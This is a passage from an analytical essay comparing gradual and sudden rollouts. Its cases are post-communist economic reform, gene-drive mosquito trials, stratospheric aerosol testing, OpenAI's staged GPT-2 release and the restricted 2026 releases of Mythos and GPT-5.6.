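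Reforming in steps can also win over people who would reject reform all at once. Suppose the chance of a good result is only 35%. Reforming all at once then loses 4 on average, so a sensible public votes against it. Reforming in steps still gains about 15, because the public can turn back with little loss, so it accepts the first reform. Dewatripont and Roland found that gradual packages may be easier to start for this reason, and that the order of reforms should build support for the later ones. *Gradualism versus Big Bang*, which simulated both strategies using earlier evidence from the region, found that even a fairly small chance of having to reverse a reform was enough to favour gradualism.

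Poland and China fit different lines of this example. In late 1989, a year of half-reform in Poland meant a year of hyperinflation, so the loss from waiting was very large. Poland had already tried partial reforms for most of a decade, and another would probably have revealed little. In China, the first reform did not depend on the next. Household farming raised harvests whether or not anyone freed the price of steel, so the half-reformed years brought a gain. If the waiting year in the example gains 10 instead of losing 10, going in steps is worth 52.5.

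### Why the comparison settles less than it seems to

Poland could not repeat China's quick success with household farming because Polish farmers already worked most of the land privately. About 29% of Polish workers were in agriculture in 1987, compared with about 70% in China in 1978. China could grow by moving people from farms into new workshops while the old factories carried on, whereas much of Poland's workforce was already in state factories that made things few people wanted.

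The Communist Party stayed in power in China and could enforce quotas, slow reform down or reverse it. Poland's Communists had just lost power, and the new government inherited officials whom Lipton and Sachs did not trust to manage anything complicated. Poland also had Western Europe next door as a market and a model, a $1 billion fund from Western governments to support its currency, and relief from debt payments.

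The two countries' methods also overlapped. Poland freed prices and trade at once, but Lipton and Sachs expected the sale of state firms to take many years, and they acknowledged that the partial reforms of the 1980s had made the sudden change easier. China reformed in steps, but its last large price reforms took only about two years.

Both sides cite Russia, which freed most prices on 2 January 1992, as evidence. Weber calls it the clearest failure of acting all at once, and notes that Russia's share of the world economy almost halved between 1990 and 2017 while China's grew nearly sixfold. By Hellman's figures, Russia was a partial reformer, where the richest fifth raised their share of income by 20 percentage points in about six years. The two descriptions are compatible, because Russia freed prices quickly but left much of the rest half done, which makes it poor evidence about either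 strategy.

Vietnam is a better comparison with China than Poland is, since it was also poor and rural and kept its communist government. In 1989 it freed prices in one step, without hyperinflation or a deep recession. Weber replies that the south of Vietnam had been under central planning only since 1976, and that output per person grew faster in China from 1990 to 2018. Both points are fair, but Vietnam's experience is still evidence against the claim that freeing prices at once must cause a collapse. It also suggests that much of the difference between Poland and China came from their starting conditions rather than from the pace of reform.

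## Gene drives and stratospheric aerosols: what a small trial can show

China's government could abandon its price reform in 1988 because officials still had the power to control prices. Nobody would have similar control over a gene that had spread through a wild species, and suddenly ending a programme that was cooling the whole planet would be dangerous in itself. Scientists are studying both technologies, mainly gene drives to fight malaria and reflective particles in the upper atmosphere to counter global warming, but nobody has deployed either at full scale. The early stages are fairly easy to design, but the last step is hard to divide into smaller ones.

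### How a gene drive spreads

An animal normally passes each gene copy to about half of its offspring. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that is passed to nearly all of them. Most current designs use CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. A mosquito that inherits the drive from one parent has it on only one of a pair of chromosomes. In the cells that make eggs or sperm, the drive cuts the other chromosome at the same spot. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive across, so almost every egg or sperm carries it.

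Suppose that the drive always copies itself and does its carriers no harm. If it makes up a share q of the gene copies in one generation, it makes up 2q − q² in the next. Starting from one copy in a thousand, it reaches about 3% after five generations, 64% after ten and 98% after twelve. An ordinary harmless gene would stay at about one in a thousand. Starting from one copy in ten thousand delays the drive by only three or four generations, so in this idealized case a release a tenth of the size spreads nearly as far and does not work as a limited first stage. Real drives copy themselves less reliably, and mosquitoes can evolve resistance.

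Target Malaria, a research consortium led from Imperial College London, is working on a gene drive that sterilises females with two copies. Males and females with one copy pass it on, until few females can lay eggs. NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports that such a drive controlled mosquitoes for a year in large cages. In December 2025, Target Malaria published a version that also produces mostly male offspring and that eliminated caged populations. Other teams want to leave the mosquitoes alive but unable to transmit the parasite.

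### The recommended path

The US National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) recommended five phases: planning, laboratory work, confined field trials, staged releases, and monitoring afterwards. Researchers would set numerical targets before they began. One hypothetical set required the target population to fall by 60% within a year and fewer than 1% of matings to be with related species over ten generations. The American cap on reactor size had no such targets.

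The World Health Organization designed this phased path for genetically modified mosquitoes in general. It works well for most of them because each phase exposes more people and more of the environment than the one before. But the WHO's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) warns that the phases are harder to separate for drives that can spread from a few insects. An outdoor cage is normally a safe intermediate step, but regulators should treat it as the first release if a few escaped mosquitoes could establish the drive in the wild.

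The WHO therefore places one strict decision between indoor work and any outdoor work. It also cautions against ending a trial without good reason after the first small release, because researchers would then miss the longer-term effects. *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (James, Collins and colleagues, 2018) had already recommended this approach, which comes from biological pest control, where people release a foreign species and expect it to stay.

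Most of the evidence for that decision has to come from laboratories, cages and computer models, which will miss some things. Suppose a mutation blocking the drive arises in one mosquito in ten million. An indoor experiment that uses 100,000 mosquitoes has about a 1% chance of including such a mosquito, while a region with a billion mosquitoes will have about a hundred. Researchers can also learn little from cages about what happens to the animals that eat mosquitoes or compete with them. A Target Malaria scientist told NewsGhana that environmental studies suggest these mosquitoes are not essential to food chains, but nobody has tested this by removing them from a whole region.

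### Burkina Faso, 2019–2025

Before releasing a gene drive, researchers can learn from outdoor releases of modified mosquitoes that don't carry one. Target Malaria planned to release sterile males first, then males whose offspring are mostly male, and only then mosquitoes with a gene drive.

On 1 July 2019 the project's team released the sterile males in Bana, a village in south-western Burkina Faso. Abdoulaye Diabaté, the project's lead scientist, confirmed to Jean-Yves Nébié in an interview that there were 6,400 of them. The team also released unmodified siblings for comparison and marked all 14,850 insects with coloured dust.

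*Mark-release-recapture experiment in Burkina Faso demonstrates reduced fitness and dispersal* (Yao, Millogo and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers recaptured 527 marked male mosquitoes over 20 days. They recaptured about 2.3% of the modified males and 4.5% of their unmodified siblings. They estimated that a modified male had a 68% chance of surviving each day, compared with 84% for a sibling, which gives an average life of about three days instead of six. The modified males also travelled less far before recapture. Over the next seven months, the team tested about 1,090 mosquitoes from the area and found the modification in none of them.

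These results are useful for planning later releases, and the team practised obtaining permits, explaining the work to villagers and tracking insects. But sterile males leave no descendants, so the modification was bound to disappear. The release could not show how a drive would spread or what effects it would have.

The second kind of mosquito, which produced about 95% male offspring and still carried no gene drive, took six more years to reach the field. In July 2025 Burkina Faso's biosafety and environmental agencies approved a small release, as did an ethics committee and the villages concerned. Target Malaria released the mosquitoes on 11 August. On 18 August the authorities ordered the team to suspend all its activities, and on 22 August the government ended the project. APAnews' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* reports that officials sealed the facilities and planned to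 destroy the remaining samples.

The government cited biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. Adegoke (2025), in *Burkina Faso shuts down Gates-backed malaria research hub*, describes how local anti-Western activists had campaigned against the project. The African Centre for Biodiversity (2025) published a statement that accused the project of using intimidation and false promises to get villagers' consent. Target Malaria replied that it had followed national law since 2012.

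The release was a week old when the order came, so its results are very unlikely to have been the reason. Stopping was also easy, because a modification without a drive dies out by itself. If the team had released a drive, the government could still have sealed the laboratories, but the mosquitoes outside would have kept breeding. The three approvals and the villages' agreement lasted about a month. A drive would need political support for years, and in neighbouring countries as well, because a released drive, as the National Academies put it, "knows no political boundaries". I think this is the most important lesson of the 2025 release, though the team had not set out to test it.

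Nobody has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild. Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials in an African country by 2030, and Ugandan researchers are studying a mostly male strain indoors. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024. If drives could eventually prevent a fifth of those deaths, a figure chosen only for illustration, each year of delay would mean about 120,000 more deaths.

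### Drives that fade or stay local

Some researchers are designing gene drives that could be released and then withdrawn, which would add a reversible stage between releasing non-driving mosquitoes and releasing a drive that spreads indefinitely.

A split drive keeps its parts in different places in the genome. One part can copy itself only in mosquitoes that also inherit the cutting enzyme, which passes to only half of the offspring, like any other gene. As the enzyme becomes rarer, the drive stalls. The National Academies recommend the method for containing laboratory work and see only a remote possibility that the parts would recombine into a complete drive. They also describe drives that would destroy themselves over time or when exposed to a particular chemical.

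Another approach rearranges the chromosomes so that matings between modified and wild mosquitoes produce fewer surviving offspring. The rarer type mates mostly with the other type, so it loses a larger share of its offspring. If the two types are otherwise equally healthy, the modification spreads only once it makes up more than half of the population, and arriving wild mosquitoes make it harder to spread. People could remove it by releasing enough wild mosquitoes to push it below that threshold. But starting such a drive in Bana, where Yao and colleagues estimated 28,000 to 37,000 adult males, would take the release of tens of thousands of mosquitoes.

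These designs give up much of what makes drives attractive. The WHO notes that they protect smaller areas for less time and need more production and repeated releases, which poor countries would have to pay for. A local drive could show whether malaria falls and whether the local ecosystem suffers, but not how a self-sustaining drive would behave across a continent, where it would encounter more related species and resistance would have more chances to develop. A local drive would still test much more than sterile males can, and the WHO advises developers to consider a self-limiting version first.

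A reversal drive is meant to undo an earlier drive by spreading a corrected version of the gene. When the National Academies published their report, researchers had demonstrated one only in the laboratory. A reversal drive would leave the cutting machinery in the genome and could not by itself repair damage to an ecosystem. It would also be a second irreversible release, made in a hurry.

### Cooling the planet with particles

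The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer above the weather. The gas formed tiny droplets that reflected sunlight, and the world cooled by about half a degree for more than a year. Stratospheric aerosol injection would do the same deliberately, with aircraft or balloons. Particles last much longer there than in the lower atmosphere, where rain washes them out, but they still fall within a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them.

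Stratospheric aerosols would have to cut the sunlight that the Earth absorbs by about 1.5% to offset the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They would not remove any carbon dioxide. Climate scientist Alan Robock's *Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering* lists possible side effects, including damage to the ozone layer, changes in regional rainfall, whiter skies and less solar power.

In 2010 Robock and others argued that nobody could test stratospheric aerosol injection without doing it at full scale. One reason was that particles behave differently when sprayed into clean air than into an existing aerosol cloud. In a lasting programme, new sulphur would settle on old droplets and make them larger, and larger droplets reflect less sunlight per tonne and fall sooner. A small experiment could test a nozzle and follow the droplets for a few hours, but it could not reproduce this growth.

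The other reason is that a small cooling would be indistinguishable from the climate's ordinary variation from year to year. Volcanic eruptions in 2008 and 2009 released about 1.5 and 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, each roughly a tenth of Pinatubo's output, and scientists could not distinguish any effect on the climate from that variation. A programme large enough to have a measurable effect might also weaken the summer rains in Africa and Asia, on which more than two billion people depend for food and water. The test could not be confined to the Arctic either, because in models, particles released there cooled the Earth as far south as 30° north.

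### How long a test would take

MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, agreed with much of this but calculated how much a smaller programme could reveal. In a climate model, they dimmed and brightened the sun in regular cycles and measured how strongly temperature and rainfall followed. A cycle is easier to detect than a small, steady change because few other influences on the climate rise and fall with the same timing.

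The calculation measures the strength of a test in watts per square metre of sunlight kept out. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts. If the test has a strength of u watts and lasts N years, then:

Relative error = 1 / (s × u × √N)

Here s is the strength of the signal compared with natural variation. It is 0.83 for the world's average temperature but only 0.27 for rainfall over India. A test at half the strength must run four times as long to reach the same accuracy. The next table gives the formula's results for a test of 1 watt, just over a quarter of what would offset a doubling of carbon dioxide.

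| What the test measures | Years until the error is 50% of the effect | Years until the error is 25% of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average world temperature | 6 | 23 |
| Rainfall over all land | 9 | 37 |
| Temperature over India | 37 | 147 |
| Rainfall over India | 55 | 220 |

Less accuracy may be enough if the main aim is to rule out an extreme response. MacMynowski and colleagues found that ten years at 0.4 watts would give 90% confidence that the climate's response to 3.7 watts was at most 1.5°C stronger than measured. This limit is loose, because the standard range for the response was already 1°C to 3°C, but it would help exclude the worst cases.

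The same test would provide almost no information about Indian rainfall. By the formula, it would have about a one in ten chance of detecting the change the model predicts, with a false alarm rate of one in twenty. Finding no change after ten years would therefore be very weak evidence of safety. At 1 watt, detecting a local temperature change would take more than fifty years over most of the planet. MacMynowski and colleagues point out that local changes so hard to detect are also likely to be small. That is somewhat reassuring, though a slightly higher risk of drought could matter to farmers long before anyone could prove it.

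Cycles also distort the measured effects. Land responds to a change in sunlight faster than the ocean does, and the temperature difference between them drives the monsoon. In the model, two-year cycles changed Indian rainfall up to seven times as much per degree of cooling as a lasting programme would. Volcanic eruptions are also brief, so they can exaggerate the danger to rainfall too. No short test can reveal slow effects such as changes in ocean currents. The calculation dimmed the sun directly, so it also left out particle growth.

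So Robock's side went too far in claiming that nothing could be learned about the climate's response without full-scale deployment. But MacMynowski and colleagues call their tests "sub-scale deployment", which seems accurate. Steadily holding back 1 watt would cool their model by about 0.6°C, slightly more than Pinatubo cooled the real world. The philosopher Martin Bunzl, quoted in The Nation's *Why Geoengineering Is ‘Untested and Untestable’*, contrasts this with a vaccine, which doctors can try on one person without putting everyone else at risk. An aerosol test would include everyone on Earth, even at a tenth of full strength.

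### Termination shock

A government that disliked the results could stop sending up aircraft, and most of the particles would be gone within a year or two. But the carbon dioxide would remain, and the warming that the particles had been offsetting would return quickly, which scientists call termination shock.

If an aerosol programme were offsetting 1°C of warming and two-thirds of that returned within ten years of a sudden stop, the world would warm by about 0.7°C in that decade, on top of the usual 0.2°C or so. Farmers, forests and coral reefs would have much less time to adjust than if the programme had never existed.

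Defenders of the idea reply that the danger can be avoided. A government that wanted to end the programme could reduce the dose gradually. Over fifty years, the same 1°C of warming would come at 0.2°C a decade, which is unpleasant but much less abrupt. After an accident or an attack on the aircraft, operators would have some months to resume before much warming returned, and countries could keep spare aircraft and particles ready. Ending a programme that masked only 0.2°C would also cause little warming.

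These replies work well against technical failures and less well against a war or a long political dispute. They also require someone else to be able to take over. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a Harvard finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature. That is reassuring about who might start a programme, but if few countries could run one, there would also be few able to restart it after a stoppage.

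People can safely stop a small stratospheric aerosol programme, but they can hardly measure its effects. Once the programme is large enough for its effects to be measured, stopping it suddenly is dangerous. This difficulty for staging is an unusually clear case of Collingridge's dilemma.

### Experiments and companies

Outdoor research has barely begun. Harvard University ended the best-known project, a balloon experiment called SCoPEx, in 2024 without releasing any particles. In September 2026 the research organisation Reflective published its *SAI Research Roadmap*, which divides the work into four phases, with decision points along the way.

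| Phase | Time | Cost | Expected cut in uncertainty about cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of existing evidence | 2–3 years | $30–75 million | — |
| Small outdoor experiments on particles | 4–8 years | $70–150 million | about 25% |
| Spread of particles around the globe | 4–11 years | $270 million–$1.14 billion | about 66% |
| Cooling, with monitoring | ongoing | not yet estimated | — |

The first three phases would take between 10 and 22 years if run back to back. They mainly address how particles grow and move, which Robock and others thought small tests could not settle. But Reflective leaves checking for unexpected effects to the last phase, when the cooling has already begun. Gruener (2026) writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that the aim is to find out whether the world could ever use the method responsibly or should rule it out.

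Private companies are also involved. Make Sunsets, a small American firm, sends up balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits". Stardust, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, has raised $75 million to develop its own particles and wants governments as customers, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). Stardust estimates that releasing about a million tonnes of particles a year would cool the world by half a degree and cost about $10 billion a year.

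The company hopes that particles of silica and calcium carbonate will be safer than sulphur. David Keith, who worked on the 2011 calculation, accused it of greatly exaggerating its confidence in this, according to Último Segundo's *Empresa quer resfriar a Terra usando casca de ovo* (2026). The physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert objected that small tests do not reveal how the whole planet would respond. New particles may avoid some of sulphur's side effects, but they lack its main advantage, which is the evidence from volcanic eruptions. Kushnir (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, argues that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would need.

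### Where the gates belong

A gene drive's effects on mosquitoes could become visible within a few years, but by then people could do little to change them. People can keep adjusting the dose in an aerosol programme, but its effects on rainfall could take decades to measure. Extra stages would therefore help the two programmes in different ways.

Making the first release of a self-sustaining drive smaller gains little. The useful stages come before that release, in cage studies, field trials of non-driving mosquitoes and trials of drives that stay local. Neighbouring countries would also have to agree before the release, since none of them could opt out later. Releasing on an island offers some extra protection, provided no mosquito leaves by boat or air.

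A slow increase in the dose is more useful with aerosols, because it would keep sudden stops tolerable for longer and might expose an extreme response early. But the evidence for moving from one stage to the next would usually be inconclusive. A rule to continue unless someone proves harm would almost certainly take the programme to full size, whatever its effect on the monsoon, while a rule to continue only after someone proves safety would probably stop it within the first few stages. Governments would have to choose between these rules before the first flight, and the choice would matter more than the number of stages.

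## GPT-2: the first staged release of a language model

Like a gene drive after its release, a computer file can't be recalled once enough people have copied it. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research company in San Francisco, thought its language model GPT-2 was too risky to publish. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI went on to publish GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, watching for problems after each release.

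A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, or weights, which training adjusts to improve the model's predictions. Models with more parameters usually write better. GPT-2 learned from 8 million web pages, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as OpenAI's previous model. AI researchers usually published their models' weights so that anyone could run or alter the models.

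### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* but released only the smallest version. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam. GPT-2 sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water, but it could produce a convincing page after a few tries. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

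At first OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It began calling the process a staged release in May, when it published the second version.

| Month (2019) | Parameters | Published at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | A standard contract for sharing unreleased models |
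| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.

All four versions of GPT-2 existed before the first was released, so outside researchers could examine the final version while the public had only the earlier ones. This is not possible with a rocket that has not been built.

### What OpenAI learned between stages

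OpenAI shared the larger versions early with researchers at Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes long negotiations over the contracts. Partners could not pass the model on and had to show OpenAI their papers 30 days before submitting them to a publisher.

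Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her co-author Miles McCain tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. They gave each version the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it generate the rest. For each of the three larger versions, 200 people read a story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was on a scale from 1 to 10. The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. One reader complained that a story mentioned two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but nobody wrote that a machine might be the author.

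The last gain was small enough to be chance, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for releasing the largest version. But the largest version was clearly more convincing than the 355-million-parameter version, and the gain looked small only in comparison with the version OpenAI had just released. A release check that compares each stage only with the one before can allow a long series of small increases that nobody would have accepted as a single step.

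Text from the larger versions of GPT-2 was harder to detect. A simple detector was right 88% of the time on the smallest version and 74% on the largest (guessing would be right 50% of the time). OpenAI's best detector was about 95% accurate on the largest version, but its accuracy depended on its training data. In one comparison, a detector trained on the smallest version's text was 99% accurate on that version but only 79% accurate on the largest. A detector trained on the largest version's text was 96% accurate on the largest.

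So training a detector on a small model's output did not fully prepare it for a larger model's. OpenAI sensibly addressed this by publishing samples from all four versions in May, which let others build detectors six months before they could use the largest model.

Even 95% accuracy is too low for most practical purposes. Suppose that 10,000 of a website's million posts are machine-written. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of post will catch 9,500 of them but also wrongly flag 49,500 human-written posts, so about five in six of its flags will be wrong. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 99.9%, about one flag in eleven would be wrong.

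The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 by training it further on the writings of four extremist movements. It then produced propaganda that was fairly consistent with each ideology. An existing detector caught only a small share of this propaganda, though it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's.

OpenAI also watched public websites and forums where people had organised disinformation or harassment before. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people with little technical skill, and this had declined by May. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion. By November OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no code for doing so. OpenAI could learn little from this monitoring about governments or skilled criminals, whom it considered most likely to have the means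 and motive for misuse.

OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings, or misuse of the third version, could change its plans, but it did not say how serious either would have to be. It then learned that extremists could adapt the model and that detection was unreliable, and it released the largest version anyway. That may well have been the right decision, given how little misuse it had found. But without a rule set in advance, it is hard to tell what result would have led OpenAI to withhold the model.

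### The copies

OpenAI knew from the start that others could rebuild the model. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that doing so would cost roughly $50,000 to $100,000 and take a couple of months or more.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, tried to replicate GPT-2 that spring on computers that Google lent for free. According to Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, the project took about 200 hours and €600 to €800. Leahy planned to publish the result on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to, but decided against it after talking to OpenAI and other researchers.

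The copy was much weaker than the original. Leahy's *Addendum* compares them by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it guesses the next one. On a test that requires following a long passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and the copy 109. Leahy still held the copy back, partly because someone could have used it as a shortcut to a better model, and partly because publishing it would have undermined the case for caution.

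Soon after OpenAI released its third version in August, two master's students at Brown University, working with colleagues, published a model the same size as the one OpenAI was still withholding. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) reported similar scores on most tests. The students had never worked on language models before, and they used about $50,000 worth of computing. They argued that many others could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to recognise machine-written text.

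OpenAI therefore kept a model of this size from the public for about six months rather than nine. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and it noted that the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. By November other developers had published models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI completed the last stage partly to give other developers an example of a full staged release.

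A gate that one company controls works only as long as everyone else who could go ahead also waits. If six groups can copy a model and each independently has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all six do is about 26%. The Atomic Energy Commission could refuse a permit to any American utility, but nobody had similar power over language models in 2019. OpenAI could not find out how far most of the copying efforts had got, and Solaiman and colleagues recommended that laboratories tell each other more about unpublished work.

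Some groups followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington at first held back the larger versions of Grover, a model for writing and detecting fake news. Hugging Face, a company that makes language software, also kept some models private.

Access restrictions can also fail through leaks. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service in 2022 and planned to release the weights later. Someone leaked them after 12 days.

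### The dispute over withholding GPT-2

Howard reported that most academics in natural language processing disliked OpenAI's decision. Many said GPT-2 was just a larger version of an earlier model and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to attract publicity.

Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), published in The Gradient, made a more detailed case for publishing the model. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. People who know that photographs can be fake are harder to fool, whereas knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it. Zhang therefore argued that the best defence against GPT-2 was to let everyone see what it could do, and that secrecy would stop other researchers from checking OpenAI's results and building on them. Zhang accepted a short delay for especially risky models,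 provided the developer committed to a release date.

Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* that photo editing was a poor comparison, because people mostly communicate in words. A program that could write endless plausible comments might make anything appear to have public support. Zelikman expected others to copy the model within a few months, and conceded that governments and large companies, which could gain most from misuse, could build their own. He thought the main benefit of withholding the model was that researchers and lawmakers could practice debating release rules while the consequences were still small.

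OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, gave a similar defence in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), saying that AI researchers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work and that OpenAI was creating one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staging had achieved little because GPT-2 was easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent.

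OpenAI saw no sign in 2019 of the threat it had described. The critics were probably right that GPT-2 was too unreliable to do much damage. But nobody had an established way to measure this in February, and the delay set outside researchers back only a few months. Caution about a weak model may also lead people to take the next warning less seriously.

It is harder to say whether the precedent lasted. For *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane interviewed AI researchers between 2019 and 2021 about the GPT-2 release and later attempts to control how they share their work. The study found some minor successes but slow progress overall, with resistance from researchers who expected the field to share its software openly.

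### From staged release to iterative deployment

OpenAI did not publish the weights of its next model, GPT-3. From 2020, customers used it through an online service that ran on computers OpenAI controlled. This let OpenAI watch how people used the model, block customers or withdraw the model, none of which was possible with GPT-2 once it had been published. Releases became easier to reverse, and OpenAI came to describe its approach as iterative deployment.

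In February 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that a gradual transition to very capable AI would be better than a sudden one because people and governments would have time to understand it, adapt and write laws. He also argued that developers would learn faster from real use than from trying to foresee everything. GPT-2 had already provided small examples of this. OpenAI had worried mainly about fake news, but people used the model to complete code, correct grammar and run text games. Altman acknowledged that the dangers of deployment might one day outweigh its benefits, and said OpenAI would then change its plans.

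By 2025 OpenAI had changed its view of GPT-2. It explained that it had once expected very capable AI to arrive in a sudden jump, which it could prepare for only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, so the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one. This doctrine depends on the forecast of gradual progress. If abilities arrive in jumps, developers may learn little about the next system from the current one, much as detectors trained on the smallest GPT-2 did poorly on the largest. It is even less certain that such lessons would carry over to superintelligence.

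Releases can also speed up the technology that society is adapting to. Howard pointed out that it is often harder to show that something is possible than to repeat it. The February announcement showed every laboratory that a larger model of a familiar kind would write much better, and Leahy and the Brown students began replicating the model without needing OpenAI's weights. Later releases drew in more competitors, so the time that gradual release gives the public depends partly on how quickly competitors follow.

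Other sceptics think that staging adds little while each new model is only slightly better than those already available. If the previous model did not cause a disaster, one that is 5% better probably won't either. A developer that tests carefully for dangerous abilities, allows a margin for error and watches for misuse may learn little more from a narrow first release. But this argument applies only while small advances are harmless. Once a modest improvement could let someone cause a catastrophe, releasing the model to a small group for a few weeks first could matter a great deal, especially if the developer's own tests are poor. That first release would need to limit what users can do as well as how many there are, for example by not letting them fine-tune the model.

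By 2026 the developers of the strongest models had reached that point with some of them. Anthropic released Mythos first to a restricted group of users, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6.

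## Mythos and GPT-5.6: restricted release in 2026

Most software contains unnoticed mistakes, and some of these, called vulnerabilities, let an attacker steal data or take over a computer. A tool that finds vulnerabilities quickly helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. By early 2026 Anthropic had such a tool, a language model called Mythos, and in April it gave defenders access first. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.6 in June, but only because the US government asked it to.

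### From February to July

| Date (2026) | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic starts using Mythos internally |
| 7 April | About 50 partner organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, and a few partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws both new models from everyone |
| 26 June | Some US organisations regain Mythos 5, and about 20 companies get GPT-5.6 |
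| 1 July | The public regains Fable 5 |
| 9 July | The public gets GPT-5.6 |

Anthropic used Mythos for six weeks before announcing it, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. It shared the model through Project Glasswing, in which companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft used a version called Mythos Preview to search for flaws. Anthropic argued that a broad release would help attackers too much, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026).

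On 2 June, Anthropic still said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5, which had the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5 but added classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before, and the US and British governments had helped test them.

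On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restriction in a letter dated 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

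OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The restricted stage lasted 13 days.

### What the partners found and repaired

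Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders time to repair software flaws before attackers could use models like Mythos to exploit them. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and feared that some would release them without safeguards. The restricted stage therefore served more to help defenders prepare than to test Mythos, and its value depended on how fast they could make repairs.

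After a month, the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Repairs went much more slowly, at least in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than a thousand such projects, and the table shows its progress as of 22 May.

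| Flaws in open-source projects | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos rated as high or critical | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Turned out to be real | 1,587 |
| Turned out to be high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws that Anthropic reported without checking because maintainers asked for them directly. About 62% of the flaws that people checked were as serious as Mythos had estimated, so the full list probably contained nearly 3,900 serious ones. Maintainers had repaired 75, or about one in fifty. Even if they had made all those repairs in the 45 days since the launch, fixing the rest at that pace would take more than six years.

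Anthropic expected the pace of repairs to rise, because by convention maintainers have 90 days before a finder publishes the details. It also thought it was missing some unannounced repairs. But it acknowledged a bottleneck, because someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has fixed it already and write a report, and then a maintainer has to design a patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

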